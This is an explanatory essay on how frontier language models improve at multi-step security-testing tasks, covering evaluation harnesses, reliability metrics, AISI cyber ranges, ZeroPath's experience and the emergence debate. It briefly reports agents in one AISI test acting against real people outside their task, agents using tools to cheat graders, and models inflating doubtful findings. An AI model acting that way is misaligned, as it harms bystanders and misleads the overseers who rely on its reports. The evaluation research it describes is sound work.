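# Quantitative and qualitative improvement in frontier language models on multi-step practical tasks such as security testing

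## What it means for a model to improve in degree or in kind

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to produce text of its own. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers release new models every few months, and a new model usually scores higher than its predecessor on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The higher score can reflect a quantitative improvement, or change of degree, in which the new model succeeds more often at tasks the old one already managed some of the time. It can also reflect a qualitative improvement, or change in kind, in which the new model finishes tasks the old one never finished, or finishes tasks so regularly that people can leave the work to it.

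Security testing is a good place to study the difference between improvement in degree and improvement in kind. Testers attack software or a computer network, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses. Their tasks range from questions that take a minute to intrusions that take days, and someone can check whether an intruder got in.

### What happens in a run

By itself, a model only produces text. To test anything, it needs a harness, which is software that turns the model's text into commands, runs them with tools such as a command line or a web browser, returns the results, manages the model's memory and decides when to stop. A model working in this loop is an agent, and one complete attempt at a task is a run. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly describes tests of agents as tests of tool use in a multi-turn feedback loop, and gives the search for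 security flaws as an example.

The grader should check what the agent did and ignore what it claims to have done. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Anthropic, gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In a security test, the outcome could be whether the agent obtained a hidden string that it could get only by breaking in, or whether it gained control of a machine that it should not control.

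The same agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next, so evaluators repeat runs and average the results. For its shorter security exercises, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, reports an average over 70 tasks with five attempts at each, or 350 runs in total. If that average rose from 50% to 60%, the new model would have succeeded in 35 more runs. The score would be the same whether seven tasks went from failing every attempt to passing every attempt, or 35 tasks each passed one more attempt out of five.

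*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently an agent succeeds or fails when it repeats the same task, which average accuracy does not show. For each task, it computes (2*p* − 1)² from the success rate *p* over repeated runs, then averages the results over all tasks. An agent that always solves one half of the tasks and never solves the other half scores 1, while an agent that solves every task half the time scores 0, although both have 50% accuracy. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, consistency of outcome stayed low, and overall reliability rose far less than accuracy did. The two benchmarks cover general office-style assistance and simulated customer service, with a single harness for each, so the finding is a reason to check security agents for the same gap but does not prove that they have it.

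A score also depends on the harness, the software around the model, and on the token budget, the most text the model may read and write in a run. Developers count this text in word fragments called tokens. In an experiment described in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute improved the harness but kept the same model. Success on a set of security tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and the better harness reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens the plain one used. An agent that exhausts its budget fails, even if it was close to succeeding. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that a low score may reflect the budget and not the model, and they ask evaluators to compare generations of models at matched budgets. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports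 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, solved five of the institute's six longest exercises every time. Once the testers lifted the limit, it solved the sixth every time as well.

### The ladder of security tasks

Security tasks form a rough ladder, ordered by how much has to go right between the start and the goal.

The simplest task is to answer a question about code. For example, a tester shows the model a thirty-line function and asks whether the code checks who made a request before deleting an account. The model can answer by reading the function, without tools, and a mistake affects only that answer.

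A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained puzzle in which the agent must recover a hidden string, for example from the administrator's page of a small practice website. Even within this one type of task, difficulty varies widely. *Cybench* (2024), an early benchmark of such puzzles, lists some with a reference solving time of two minutes and another at just over six hours. Some benchmarks give partial credit. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) tested ten agents on ten challenges, with three runs each, and counted the checkpoints that each agent passed. The strongest agent passed about a third of them on average, which an agent could in principle do without solving a single challenge.

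In harder tasks, the agent looks for an unknown vulnerability in a large codebase, such as the full source code of a widely used file-transfer program. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to break a program's security, and it is a zero-day if the maintainers do not yet know about it. Someone has to judge each report on its merits, because there is no hidden string to recover and there may be no flaw at all. *BountyBench* (2025) makes such work easier to score by building 40 tasks from bug bounties, the rewards that software projects pay for reported flaws, in real codebases such as curl and Django. The graders then know what there is to find, but the flaws are already public.

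The next step is turning a flaw into an exploit, a working program or input that takes advantage of it. A tester might point the model to the weak spot in the file-transfer program and ask for an input that makes the program release a protected document. The ExploitBench benchmark tests this ability, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) uses it to compare Kimi K3 with other models.

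The hardest level is crossing a simulated network, or cyber range, where an attack of many steps can do no harm. In AISI's range The Last Ones, the agent starts with a foothold in a small company's network and has 32 steps to its final objective. McFadyen and colleagues list budgets of up to 50 million tokens for a capture-the-flag task and up to 100 million for The Last Ones, which gives a sense of the added difficulty.

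The ladder orders tasks by how long they take people, but AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and have no trouble with others that people find difficult. Progress on a lower rung also does not immediately carry over to a higher one. In its trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025, AISI found that the best models completed half of its apprentice-level exercises, but success rates remained low on the second and third of nine stages in one of its ranges. Newer models have completed whole ranges.

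### Four things people call a qualitative change

The plainest example of improvement in kind is a first solve, in which a model finishes a task that no earlier model had finished. In AISI's tests, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the cyber range Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A first solve proves that the task is possible. It is weaker evidence that older models were incapable of it, because they may have failed every run for other reasons. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails every one of many runs at a task, the most likely explanation is that the task is broken. Repeated failure can also be due to chance, since a model that succeeds one time in five will fail ten runs in a row about 11% of the time.

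People may also mean dependable success, where a task that sometimes went right now nearly always does. Anthropic describes this as a move from asking "Can we do this at all?" to asking "Can we still do this reliably?" Evaluators measure the first with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* runs, and the second with pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed. The two can differ widely. An agent that succeeds in 75% of runs gets three in a row right only about 42% of the time. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that agents completed a fair share of realistic attack tasks, but their results varied a lot from run to run and they were far from reliable over a whole attack.

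End-to-end completion means that the agent reaches the final goal without human help. If a tester tells a stuck agent that it is on the wrong track, the tester has supplied judgement the agent lacked, and a result that depended on that hint is partly the tester's. Starting conditions can also help the agent, and this help is easier to overlook. The Last Ones, for example, begins after the attacker has gained entry. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in Zero Energy, the hardest range AISI had built by December 2026, a misconfigured router gave the agents a better starting position than the designers intended.

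Models can also show behaviour that nobody had seen before, as they did on the Zero Energy range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that these two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. This was both a first solve and a dependable one. AISI also highlighted the models' original, experimental security research, in which they formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not previously observed such research, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Some of the novelty may come from the test, because Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route to the goal. The Last Ones, an older range, does have one, so an agent there had less need to invent anything.

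New behaviour can be unwelcome. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents in one of its security tests took sustained action against real people, well outside their task. New behaviour may also leave a score unchanged or lower it. In a flight-booking test, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, but the grader marked it as a failure.

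### One task and five releases

A hypothetical example shows how much these meanings can differ. In a practice network that imitates a dental clinic's, an agent starts from a receptionist's account and must read a marked file on the billing server. Each release of a model gets twenty runs. In ten of them, a tester tells the model halfway through which machine to look at next, and in the other ten it gets no hint. Every run uses the same harness and has a budget of 10 million tokens.

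| Release | Successes with the hint | Successes without it | New behaviour | Change from the previous release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | None | (starting point) |
| 2 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | None | First solve |
| 3 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | None | Dependable success |
| 4 | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | None | Completion without help |
| 5 | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | Writes its own replacement for a broken tool | New behaviour |

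After Release 2, the developer could truthfully announce that its model can break into a clinic's network. But a security contractor who used it would most likely have nothing after a day, because eight in ten runs fail and the other two need help from someone who already knows how to get in. Release 5 would not improve any success rate, but anyone who read the records of its runs would notice a change.

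The table also shows that three of the meanings describe the same quantity, the success rate, under different conditions. Release 4 completes the task without help, which could equally be called a first solve of the unaided task. Announcements tend to leave out the conditions needed to decide which name fits.

### A working definition

From here on, a qualitative claim must name the task, the success rate, the budget and the amount of human help. "Release 4 reads the marked file in 2 of 10 unaided runs of 10 million tokens, where Release 3 did so in none" meets this standard and lets readers see how modest the achievement is, whereas "Release 4 can hack a clinic" does not meet it. For new behaviour, the success rate is the share of runs in which the behaviour appears. The claim must also state the harness along with the budget, and any comparison that changes both the harness and the model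 must disclose both changes.

AISI already writes this way about its shorter exercises. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, using AISI's setup and 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at security tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's collection. The conditions make the sentence clumsy, but each one prevents a misreading.

The definition sets no threshold for "dependable" because the right threshold depends on how much harm a failure would do and who would catch it. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest, which may be useful as an assistant yet unacceptable working alone. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton researchers therefore ask that claims about test results specify whether a person will stay in the loop.

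### Who needs the distinction

The number of runs an evaluator needs depends on the claim being tested. One clean success on a sound task is enough to show that a model can do the task, but not that it can do so dependably. The Princeton comment points out that a single success may be luck. The evaluator must also check that the success was real, since NIST and others have found that agents can use their tools to cheat.

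Even rare successes matter to a defender, because an attacker who can try ten times needs only one run to work. A 3-in-10 result on a simulated network is therefore already a reason to act. After the Zero Energy test, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The centre's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, added that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Zero Energy had no human defenders. On a network that has them, retrying is riskier because every failed attempt may raise an alarm, and *AgentCyberRange* found that agents leave warning signals when defences are active.

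The buyer of a security tool is in nearly the opposite position, because it pays for failed runs as well as successful ones, and pays staff to tell them apart. A new ability to solve a task in 2 of 10 runs may therefore be worth very little to a buyer, while a rise from 6 in 10 to 9 in 10 could change how its team works. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that better testing practice can help procurement, but that benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. The buyer needs a tool that works on its own code, within its own budget, and with the staff it has to check the results. A model can score higher on every public benchmark without improving that work, and one security company, ZeroPath, has reported that new models did not help.

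## A security company's report that new models did not help

ZeroPath sells a tool that scans source code for vulnerabilities. Dean Valentine and three friends began building it in June 2024, hoping to automate much of the work of human security testers. The tool relies on language models from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so the company could try to improve it with each release by switching to the new model. In March 2025 Valentine reported that switching models had mostly stopped improving the tool.

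### Valentine's claim and his correction

Valentine (2025) recalls in *On Recent AI Model Progress* that Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet during ZeroPath's first three months. When the company switched to it from OpenAI's GPT-4o, scores on its internal benchmark rose sharply towards the maximum. The scanner made fewer basic mistakes and wrote better descriptions of the flaws it found. The team then tried nearly every major release, including OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Public scores kept rising, but ZeroPath's internal scores hardly moved, and its developers became no better at finding new bugs. Valentine credited the scanner's later progress to ordinary engineering. Founders of start-ups in other industries told him similar stories.

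Valentine thought that models struggled to find their way around a repository too large to read at once, to infer the application's security model (who should be allowed to do what), and to understand the code well enough to see where that model breaks. In a hypothetical payroll service, for example, the agent must first find the few files that handle payslips among thousands of others. It must then work out, probably without documentation, that managers may read only their own team's payslips. Finally, it must notice that an old export function checks whether the user is a manager but not whether the payslip belongs to someone on that manager's team. According to Valentine, public security tests required none of this, because they consisted of questions about isolated blocks of code or provided a small web application with a description of the challenge.

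Valentine also posted the essay on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI researchers, as *Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit*. *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit* (Romero, 2025) notes that it went viral there. Valentine softened the essay in response to readers' questions. His first version said that only the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which users call 3.6, had brought a small gain. In a comment collected in *All of lc's Comments + Replies*, Valentine, who posts as lc, admitted that he had exaggerated the difficulties. He said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was better than 3.6, though the improvement was smaller than the previous one, and that it had become ZeroPath's main model. OpenAI's o3-mini and its other recent reasoning models performed worse than 3.6 in that role. ZeroPath had not tried the larger GPT-4.5, which cost too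 much to use in the product.

The corrected claim is much weaker than the title. Each new Anthropic model still improved the product, but by less than the one before, and OpenAI's reasoning models did not improve it at all.

A second application-security tester replied that they saw the same pattern, but they counted Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 all as big releases, and so disagreed with Valentine about how much 3.7 had added. They said that the other models had not helped, which matched Valentine's view of OpenAI's reasoning models. However, they had not yet adapted their prompts to OpenAI's models, and were unsure whether the models were weak or whether they had failed to elicit the models' best performance.

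### What the internal test could detect

A benchmark cannot measure much further improvement once scores are close to the maximum. Suppose ZeroPath's test contained 100 known flaws and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 92 of them. A later model could gain at most eight points, even if it found twice as many unknown flaws in customers' code. One reader asked whether this had happened and what percentages the models were scoring, but Valentine's essay does not give any percentages.

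This ceiling cannot be the whole explanation, because his developers also found no more new bugs than before, and that measure has no maximum. Valentine added in a comment that performance levelled off below that of a human professional, although he had not hired testers for comparison. If he was right, the internal benchmark was too easy, because a model could score near the maximum and still make mistakes that no professional would make.

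The real work may also have been too hard for progress to show. Another reader pointed out that these tasks would take a professional far longer than an hour, and the models of early 2025 usually couldn't complete tasks that long. A new model could therefore have been better at many parts of the job and still failed to finish it.

Other readers blamed the harness. ZeroPath had developed it while using particular models, and new models might need a different one. One commenter said that METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had found that OpenAI's reasoning models worked best with a substantially different harness. A developer of a coding agent said that much of the recent improvement on SWE-bench, a public benchmark of programming tasks, came from models getting better at using tools to look for relevant code. The developer added that newer models were only somewhat better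 when all the models received the same code to read. If ZeroPath's software chose the code for the model, the newer models' improved ability to search would not have helped.

Valentine's report is therefore good evidence that putting newer models into ZeroPath's product, as the company had built it, did little for its customers. Because the test was unpublished, model developers are unlikely to have trained on its answers. But the report is weak evidence about what the models could do in general, because outsiders cannot check the tasks, the scores or the number of runs, and the comparison left out the most expensive model.

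ZeroPath also has a commercial interest in the question. Valentine wrote that slow progress suited him because he was making money from models too weak to do the whole job. But he had hesitated to publish because the result might make his team look incompetent, and in the same essay he praised Claude 3.5 Sonnet for improving the product almost overnight. His commercial interest is a reason to want independent evidence, but we cannot infer from it which way he might have erred.

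### Did the laboratories cheat?

Valentine's first explanation for the gap was that AI laboratories train their models on the test answers. He argued that high scores bring the laboratories investment, staff and prestige, and that nobody had ever been sued for inflating scores this way. Almost every benchmark in OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements had a public test set. He guessed that cheating explained part of the gap, but acknowledged that models had also improved on some private benchmarks.

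A reader responded with results from Kagi, a subscription search engine that tests models on questions it keeps offline. One sample question asks for the capital of Finland but tells the model to answer "Oslo" if the city's name begins with H. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 53%, against 44% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4.5 scored 69%, against 48% for GPT-4o. Memorised answers could hardly explain these gains. But the test may be small. The same reader estimated from the percentages that it had at least 62 questions, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lead over 3.5 could be as few as six answers.

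An employee of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, said test questions can get into training data by accident, which researchers call contamination. Papers and blog posts sometimes quote the questions without marking them, so filters miss some. The employee did not work on that stage of training, but had looked into an allegation the year before by reading internal documentation and talking to the lead engineer. The employee conceded that some benchmarks might be contaminated, but was confident that Google DeepMind was not contaminating them on purpose.

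Someone who ran evaluations at OpenAI objected to the word "bullshit" and proposed "narrow" instead. They thought the evidence of large gains in mathematics and tightly defined coding tasks was overwhelming, and cited the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics contest that sets new questions each year. They granted that the public evidence for improvement on broad, loosely defined tasks was weaker.

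Both employees had reasons to defend their employers, but the Kagi scores and the results on new contest questions do not depend on what they said. Deliberate cheating is the least convincing of Valentine's three explanations. Accidental contamination may well have inflated some public scores, but it cannot explain gains on questions the models had never seen.

### Do the benchmarks track usefulness?

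Valentine's second explanation compares benchmarks with intelligence tests. A person's score on a puzzle test is some evidence of their abilities elsewhere, partly because people do not spend their lives practising the puzzles. Developers, however, can tune a model to the kind of question a benchmark contains. Valentine also complained that most benchmark puzzles were short enough for a model to read and solve in a few hundred tokens, whereas a real job requires it to use something it learned half an hour earlier.

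The Google DeepMind employee largely agreed. They wrote that the company did tune its models to prominent benchmarks, and that some of the resulting improvement probably did not carry over to other tasks. They thought benchmarks had once predicted usefulness reasonably well but mostly no longer did, because developers had begun optimizing for them. They made an exception for benchmarks that test agents, at least until models began to reach top scores on those too.

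Kagi's results, which the reader cited as evidence against cheating, also support this second explanation. GPT-4o scored slightly higher there than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet ZeroPath got its biggest improvement by replacing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The difference may be only three answers, so the order could be luck. Even so, a buyer choosing between them for security work by Kagi score would have picked the wrong one.

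Usefulness also varied by industry. A reader at a market research and consulting firm said that in about six months AI tools had gone from being worth an hour's training to being able to automate roughly half of the firm's work. When asked what that meant, the reader explained that most of it was people doing their tasks faster, and only some of it was tasks they could hand over completely. A model can help people work faster even if they have to correct its mistakes. Those mistakes mattered more to ZeroPath, which wanted a tool that could inspect code by itself.

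### Able models that report doubtful problems

The third explanation was that the models were capable enough but tended to give answers that sounded impressive. Security engineers at large companies already have more alerts than they can handle, so they want to hear only about flaws that affect software in live use, preferably software that attackers can reach from the internet. ZeroPath told the models this, but they followed the instruction only some of the time and kept reporting "potential" dangers in code that nobody could exploit. Valentine suspected that developers had trained them to sound clever in conversation, where pointing out a possible problem impresses people more than saying that the code is fine. The effects of such habits accumulate in a system that passes the output of one model call to the next.

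Readers offered remedies. One asked the model to list every mistake and then decide which ones deserved attention. The second application-security tester required each report to include an input that made the program reach the suspect line, and had separate software confirm that it did. A model cannot pass this check with a persuasive explanation alone, though the check proves only that the line runs, not that it is dangerous.

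Later results suggest that such engineering can remove most false alarms. ZeroPath says its scanner independently verifies each potential issue before reporting it. In autumn 2025, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl and had often complained about junk reports written with AI, received a batch of findings from ZeroPath and similar tools. He wrote in *A new breed of analyzers* (2025) that remarkably few were complete false positives. In a comparison of three AI scanners, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, a tester called ZeroPath's findings "intimidatingly good" and criticized a rival for large numbers of false alarms.

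In April 2026 ZeroPath tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 435 functions with known vulnerabilities. The model found up to 28.5% of them, or about 124, but its results were inconsistent and still included many false alarms. A bias toward impressive-looking results might explain the false alarms, but it does not explain why the model missed more than 300 real flaws. Some of those may have been impossible to detect without the surrounding code. In other cases the model probably failed to understand the code it was given.

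### The reversal

After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a reader on LessWrong asked whether Valentine's experience had changed since that release. Someone replied "Completely different" and described the vulnerabilities "we're finding" with the most recent models in Codex, OpenAI's coding line, as "crazy". Valentine probably wrote the reply, since the question was about his experience and the person answering belonged to a team that looks for vulnerabilities. If so, he had changed his mind about OpenAI in particular, whose reasoning models had disappointed him when he wrote his essay.

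Another reader asked in March 2026 whether the essay's view still held. In an apparent reply, a commenter who follows Solana, a blockchain platform, reported a surge of large bug bounty claims in the previous few weeks. Their friends who audit code for a living attributed the surge to AI.

The comment "Completely different" does not specify which Codex version ZeroPath was using or how many flaws it had found. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex, released that February, scored markedly higher on coding benchmarks than earlier models, but the comment may refer to another version. ZeroPath had already announced zero-days in October 2024, in projects belonging to Netflix and Salesforce among others, so the comment cannot mean that the company had only just begun to find them. More likely, the team was finding more flaws, or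 more serious ones, than before.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that models improved in tests by another security firm, Forescout. In 2026 every model completed basic vulnerability research tasks and half produced working exploits without help. A year earlier, 55% had failed the research tasks and 93% had failed to develop exploits. Forescout also sells security products. The percentages are shares of models tested, so they do not show how reliably any one model succeeded.

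ZeroPath's public statements have been less enthusiastic than the comment. In *ZeroPath Outperforms Mythos In Real World Test* (May 2026), Walker argued that the harness matters more than the model, though he expected a "substantial incremental bump" from Anthropic's Claude Mythos. He cited a Mythos scan of curl that found one minor vulnerability, whereas an earlier researcher's work with ZeroPath and other scanners had led to nearly 170 fixes. The comparison is unfair to Mythos because it scanned the code after others had already cleaned it. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg credits ZeroPath and two other AI tools with 200 to 300 fixes over the preceding eight to ten months, of which probably a dozen or more were for confirmed vulnerabilities. ZeroPath also sells a harness, so it has a commercial interest in Walker's conclusion.

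In July 2026 ZeroPath introduced CatastropheBench, a benchmark in which agents must find an unknown flaw in some of the internet's most important software and build a working exploit for it. Every current model scored zero. The company's 2024 benchmark had soon become too easy to measure improvement, and this one was still too hard. A model could therefore become considerably more useful to ZeroPath's customers without changing its score on either.

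### How Valentine's yardsticks fared

Valentine had said that he would mostly ignore exam-style scores, but that his mind could be changed by how models handled long tasks of the sort one gives an employee and by his own experience in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. By this standard, models had improved within a year. Willison (2026) wrote in January that GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 felt like an inflection point, where small improvements suddenly let models solve much harder coding problems. Like Valentine's, this is one developer's impression, but it concerns the kind of work Valentine had said he would watch.

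His favourite public test was Claude Plays Pokémon, in which Anthropic's models play a video game that takes many thousands of actions. He called the results "unsurprisingly bad" when he wrote. A reader replied with a chart showing Claude 3.7 Sonnet getting much further than earlier Sonnet models, so even his favourite test showed progress at the time. Others warned that the result depended heavily on the harness and on how much of the game's published walkthroughs the model had memorised, and one viewer of the stream thought Claude still played far worse than his seven-year-old.

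He also offered to bet that the first model to saturate Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions, would still be unemployable as a software engineer. In a comment, lc explained that an employable model could do everyday jobs for an engineering team, such as fixing an error reported by a monitoring service, moving a database cache to another cloud provider or adding a cancel button to ZeroPath's scans. These are sensible tests, but Valentine did not say what exam score would count as saturation or how often the model would have to get the jobs right. Because the bet concerns only the first model to reach that score, he could also win it even if a model released a few months later did all of those jobs dependably.

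## How small gains per step change the odds of finishing a task

A new model can do many parts of a long job better, as ZeroPath's may have done, and still not finish it. Simple arithmetic explains both why this happens and how the next small improvement can be enough to finish the task.

### The compounding formula

Suppose a task has *n* steps, an agent succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and the first failure ends the run. If success at one step does not change the odds at the next, the agent completes two steps with probability *p* × *p* and the whole task with probability *p*ⁿ.

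Similar reasoning gives the average number of steps a run completes. The agent completes at least one step with probability *p*, at least two with probability *p*², and so on. Adding these probabilities for all *n* steps gives the average, *p*(1 − *p*ⁿ)/(1 − *p*). The table applies both formulas to a task of 32 steps, the length of AISI's range The Last Ones. The figures are not predictions for that range, because its steps differ in difficulty.

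| Success rate per step | Average steps completed | Runs that finish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9 | 3% |
| 0.95 | 15 | 19% |
| 0.98 | 23 | 52% |
| 0.99 | 27 | 72% |

From the top row to the bottom, average progress triples, while the share of finished runs rises about twentyfold.

This difference can produce the first completed run. If an evaluator gives each agent ten runs, the 0.90 agent has a 71% chance of never finishing, while the 0.95 agent has an 88% chance of finishing at least once. The developer could then announce that its new model completes a task the old one never completed, although the new model is only five percentage points better at each step. An evaluator who had also counted steps would be less surprised, having seen average progress rise from 9 steps to 15.

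*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) rearranges the formula to show that a task can be ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps long before the success rate falls to a chosen level *s*. At a 50% success rate, an agent that gets 99% of steps right can complete a task of about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can complete about 693. On a benchmark of single steps, these agents would differ by less than one percentage point, and a reader could easily conclude that progress had stalled.

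### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers had already argued about a similar pattern when they compared models of different sizes. Larger models generally predict text better, and the improvement is steady enough to forecast. But *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) lists dozens of cases in which performance stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply. The paper defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, until they reached 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

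Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring rule produced the jump. A sum counts as correct only if every digit is correct, so the score roughly follows the compounding formula, with digits in place of steps. When they scored GPT-3 family models' answers to arithmetic problems by the number of wrong tokens instead, the improvement was gradual. When they used a larger set of problems, even the small models that had seemed to score zero got some sums entirely right. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

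Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They accepted that exact-match scoring could hide compounding gains, but objected that jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick an answer and there are no steps to compound. Schaeffer and colleagues explained those jumps by noting that a multiple-choice test gives credit only once the right option becomes the model's first choice, so the score can jump even if the probability of that option has been rising steadily.

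Schaeffer and colleagues expressly denied claiming that sudden abilities are always an illusion, although some readers took their reply that way, and later work contradicts the claim. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored two multiple-choice exams by the probability that the model gave to the right answer, which can rise gradually. Performance still began to rise sharply only after the model's general error in predicting text fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, also disputes that claimed abilities "evaporate" under other metrics, and notes that Schaeffer and colleagues changed the metric on only three tasks for the LaMDA models.

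Luck in training accounts for some of the disagreement. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models of the same size that differed only in their random starting conditions fell into two groups on an addition task, one that did well and one that did badly. A researcher who trains one model of each size might therefore see a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on which group each model falls into.

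*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of a real jump. The researchers followed small models through training, with ten random starts for each size, and tested whether the models could continue a repeated sequence. The probability of the correct next token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of a model and the next, just as the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers transferred the learned attention patterns to the earlier copy, it recovered most of the missing performance, so it had mainly lacked this one skill.

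These models had at most 410 million parameters, far fewer than the models that developers use as agents, and they had to predict only one token. The experiment shows that abrupt learning happens, but not how often it is the reason a model finishes a task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are.

A jump that comes entirely from the scoring rule can still matter, because some tasks have value only when finished. In the dental clinic example, an agent that completes 31 of 32 steps has not read the billing file. All-or-nothing scoring measures whether the intruder gets that file, which is what the clinic's owner cares about. Average progress is better for forecasting because it rises before any run finishes the task. It is also fairer when the parts are valuable on their own, as when a scanner finds 15 of 32 flaws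 and the maintainers can fix those 15.

### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

Most tasks are not divided into numbered steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead measured a task by how many minutes a skilled person needs to complete it. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes, however far it has already got. Statisticians call this chance the hazard.

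If an agent has a constant hazard, meaning a fixed chance of failure per unit of task length, its success rate has a half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. A constant hazard also implies fixed ratios between time horizons, the task lengths at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon only about one seventieth of it. METR had estimated horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted 0.32 given the noise in the data.

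The constant-hazard model did not fit the results of people who attempted METR's tasks. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on tasks of twelve hours. Ord wrote that the model would predict 6.25% at twelve hours, but his own rule that doubling the length squares the success rate gives about 0.4%, so the mismatch was larger than he thought. He suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also that the data mixed people of different ability.

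Hamilton (2026) then refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter for how the hazard changes as a task goes on. The hazard is constant if this parameter is 1 and falls if it is lower. Every model had a value below 1. The leading models were between 0.6 and 0.9, and humans were at about 0.37. This persuaded Ord, who withdrew his hypothesis in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

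The choice of curve matters most to people who need high reliability. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should reach 99% reliability on tasks that take a person about 52 seconds if its hazard is constant, but only on tasks of about 3 seconds if the Weibull parameter is 0.6. Hamilton found that METR's curve, which has a different shape, fitted the data about as well as the Weibull. According to Ord, the Weibull puts the 99% horizon at one twentieth of what METR's curve predicts, and the data cannot show which is right.

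Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that such curves cannot show a falling hazard because they mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent succeeds at 99% of steps in the easy ones and 90% in the hard ones. It completes about 63% of ten-step tasks. A single constant hazard would then predict 39% for twenty-step tasks, but the agent completes 47%, even though its hazard never changes within any task. Most runs on hard tasks have failed by step ten, so most of the remaining runs are on easy ones. Ord had warned of this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

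Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as to succeed once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If two successes at the shorter task are more likely than one at the longer task, the hazard is rising during the task. A constant hazard also means that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time should be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. In METR's data, that length is shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4, according to a calculation by Merlet Echavarría that Zhao cites.

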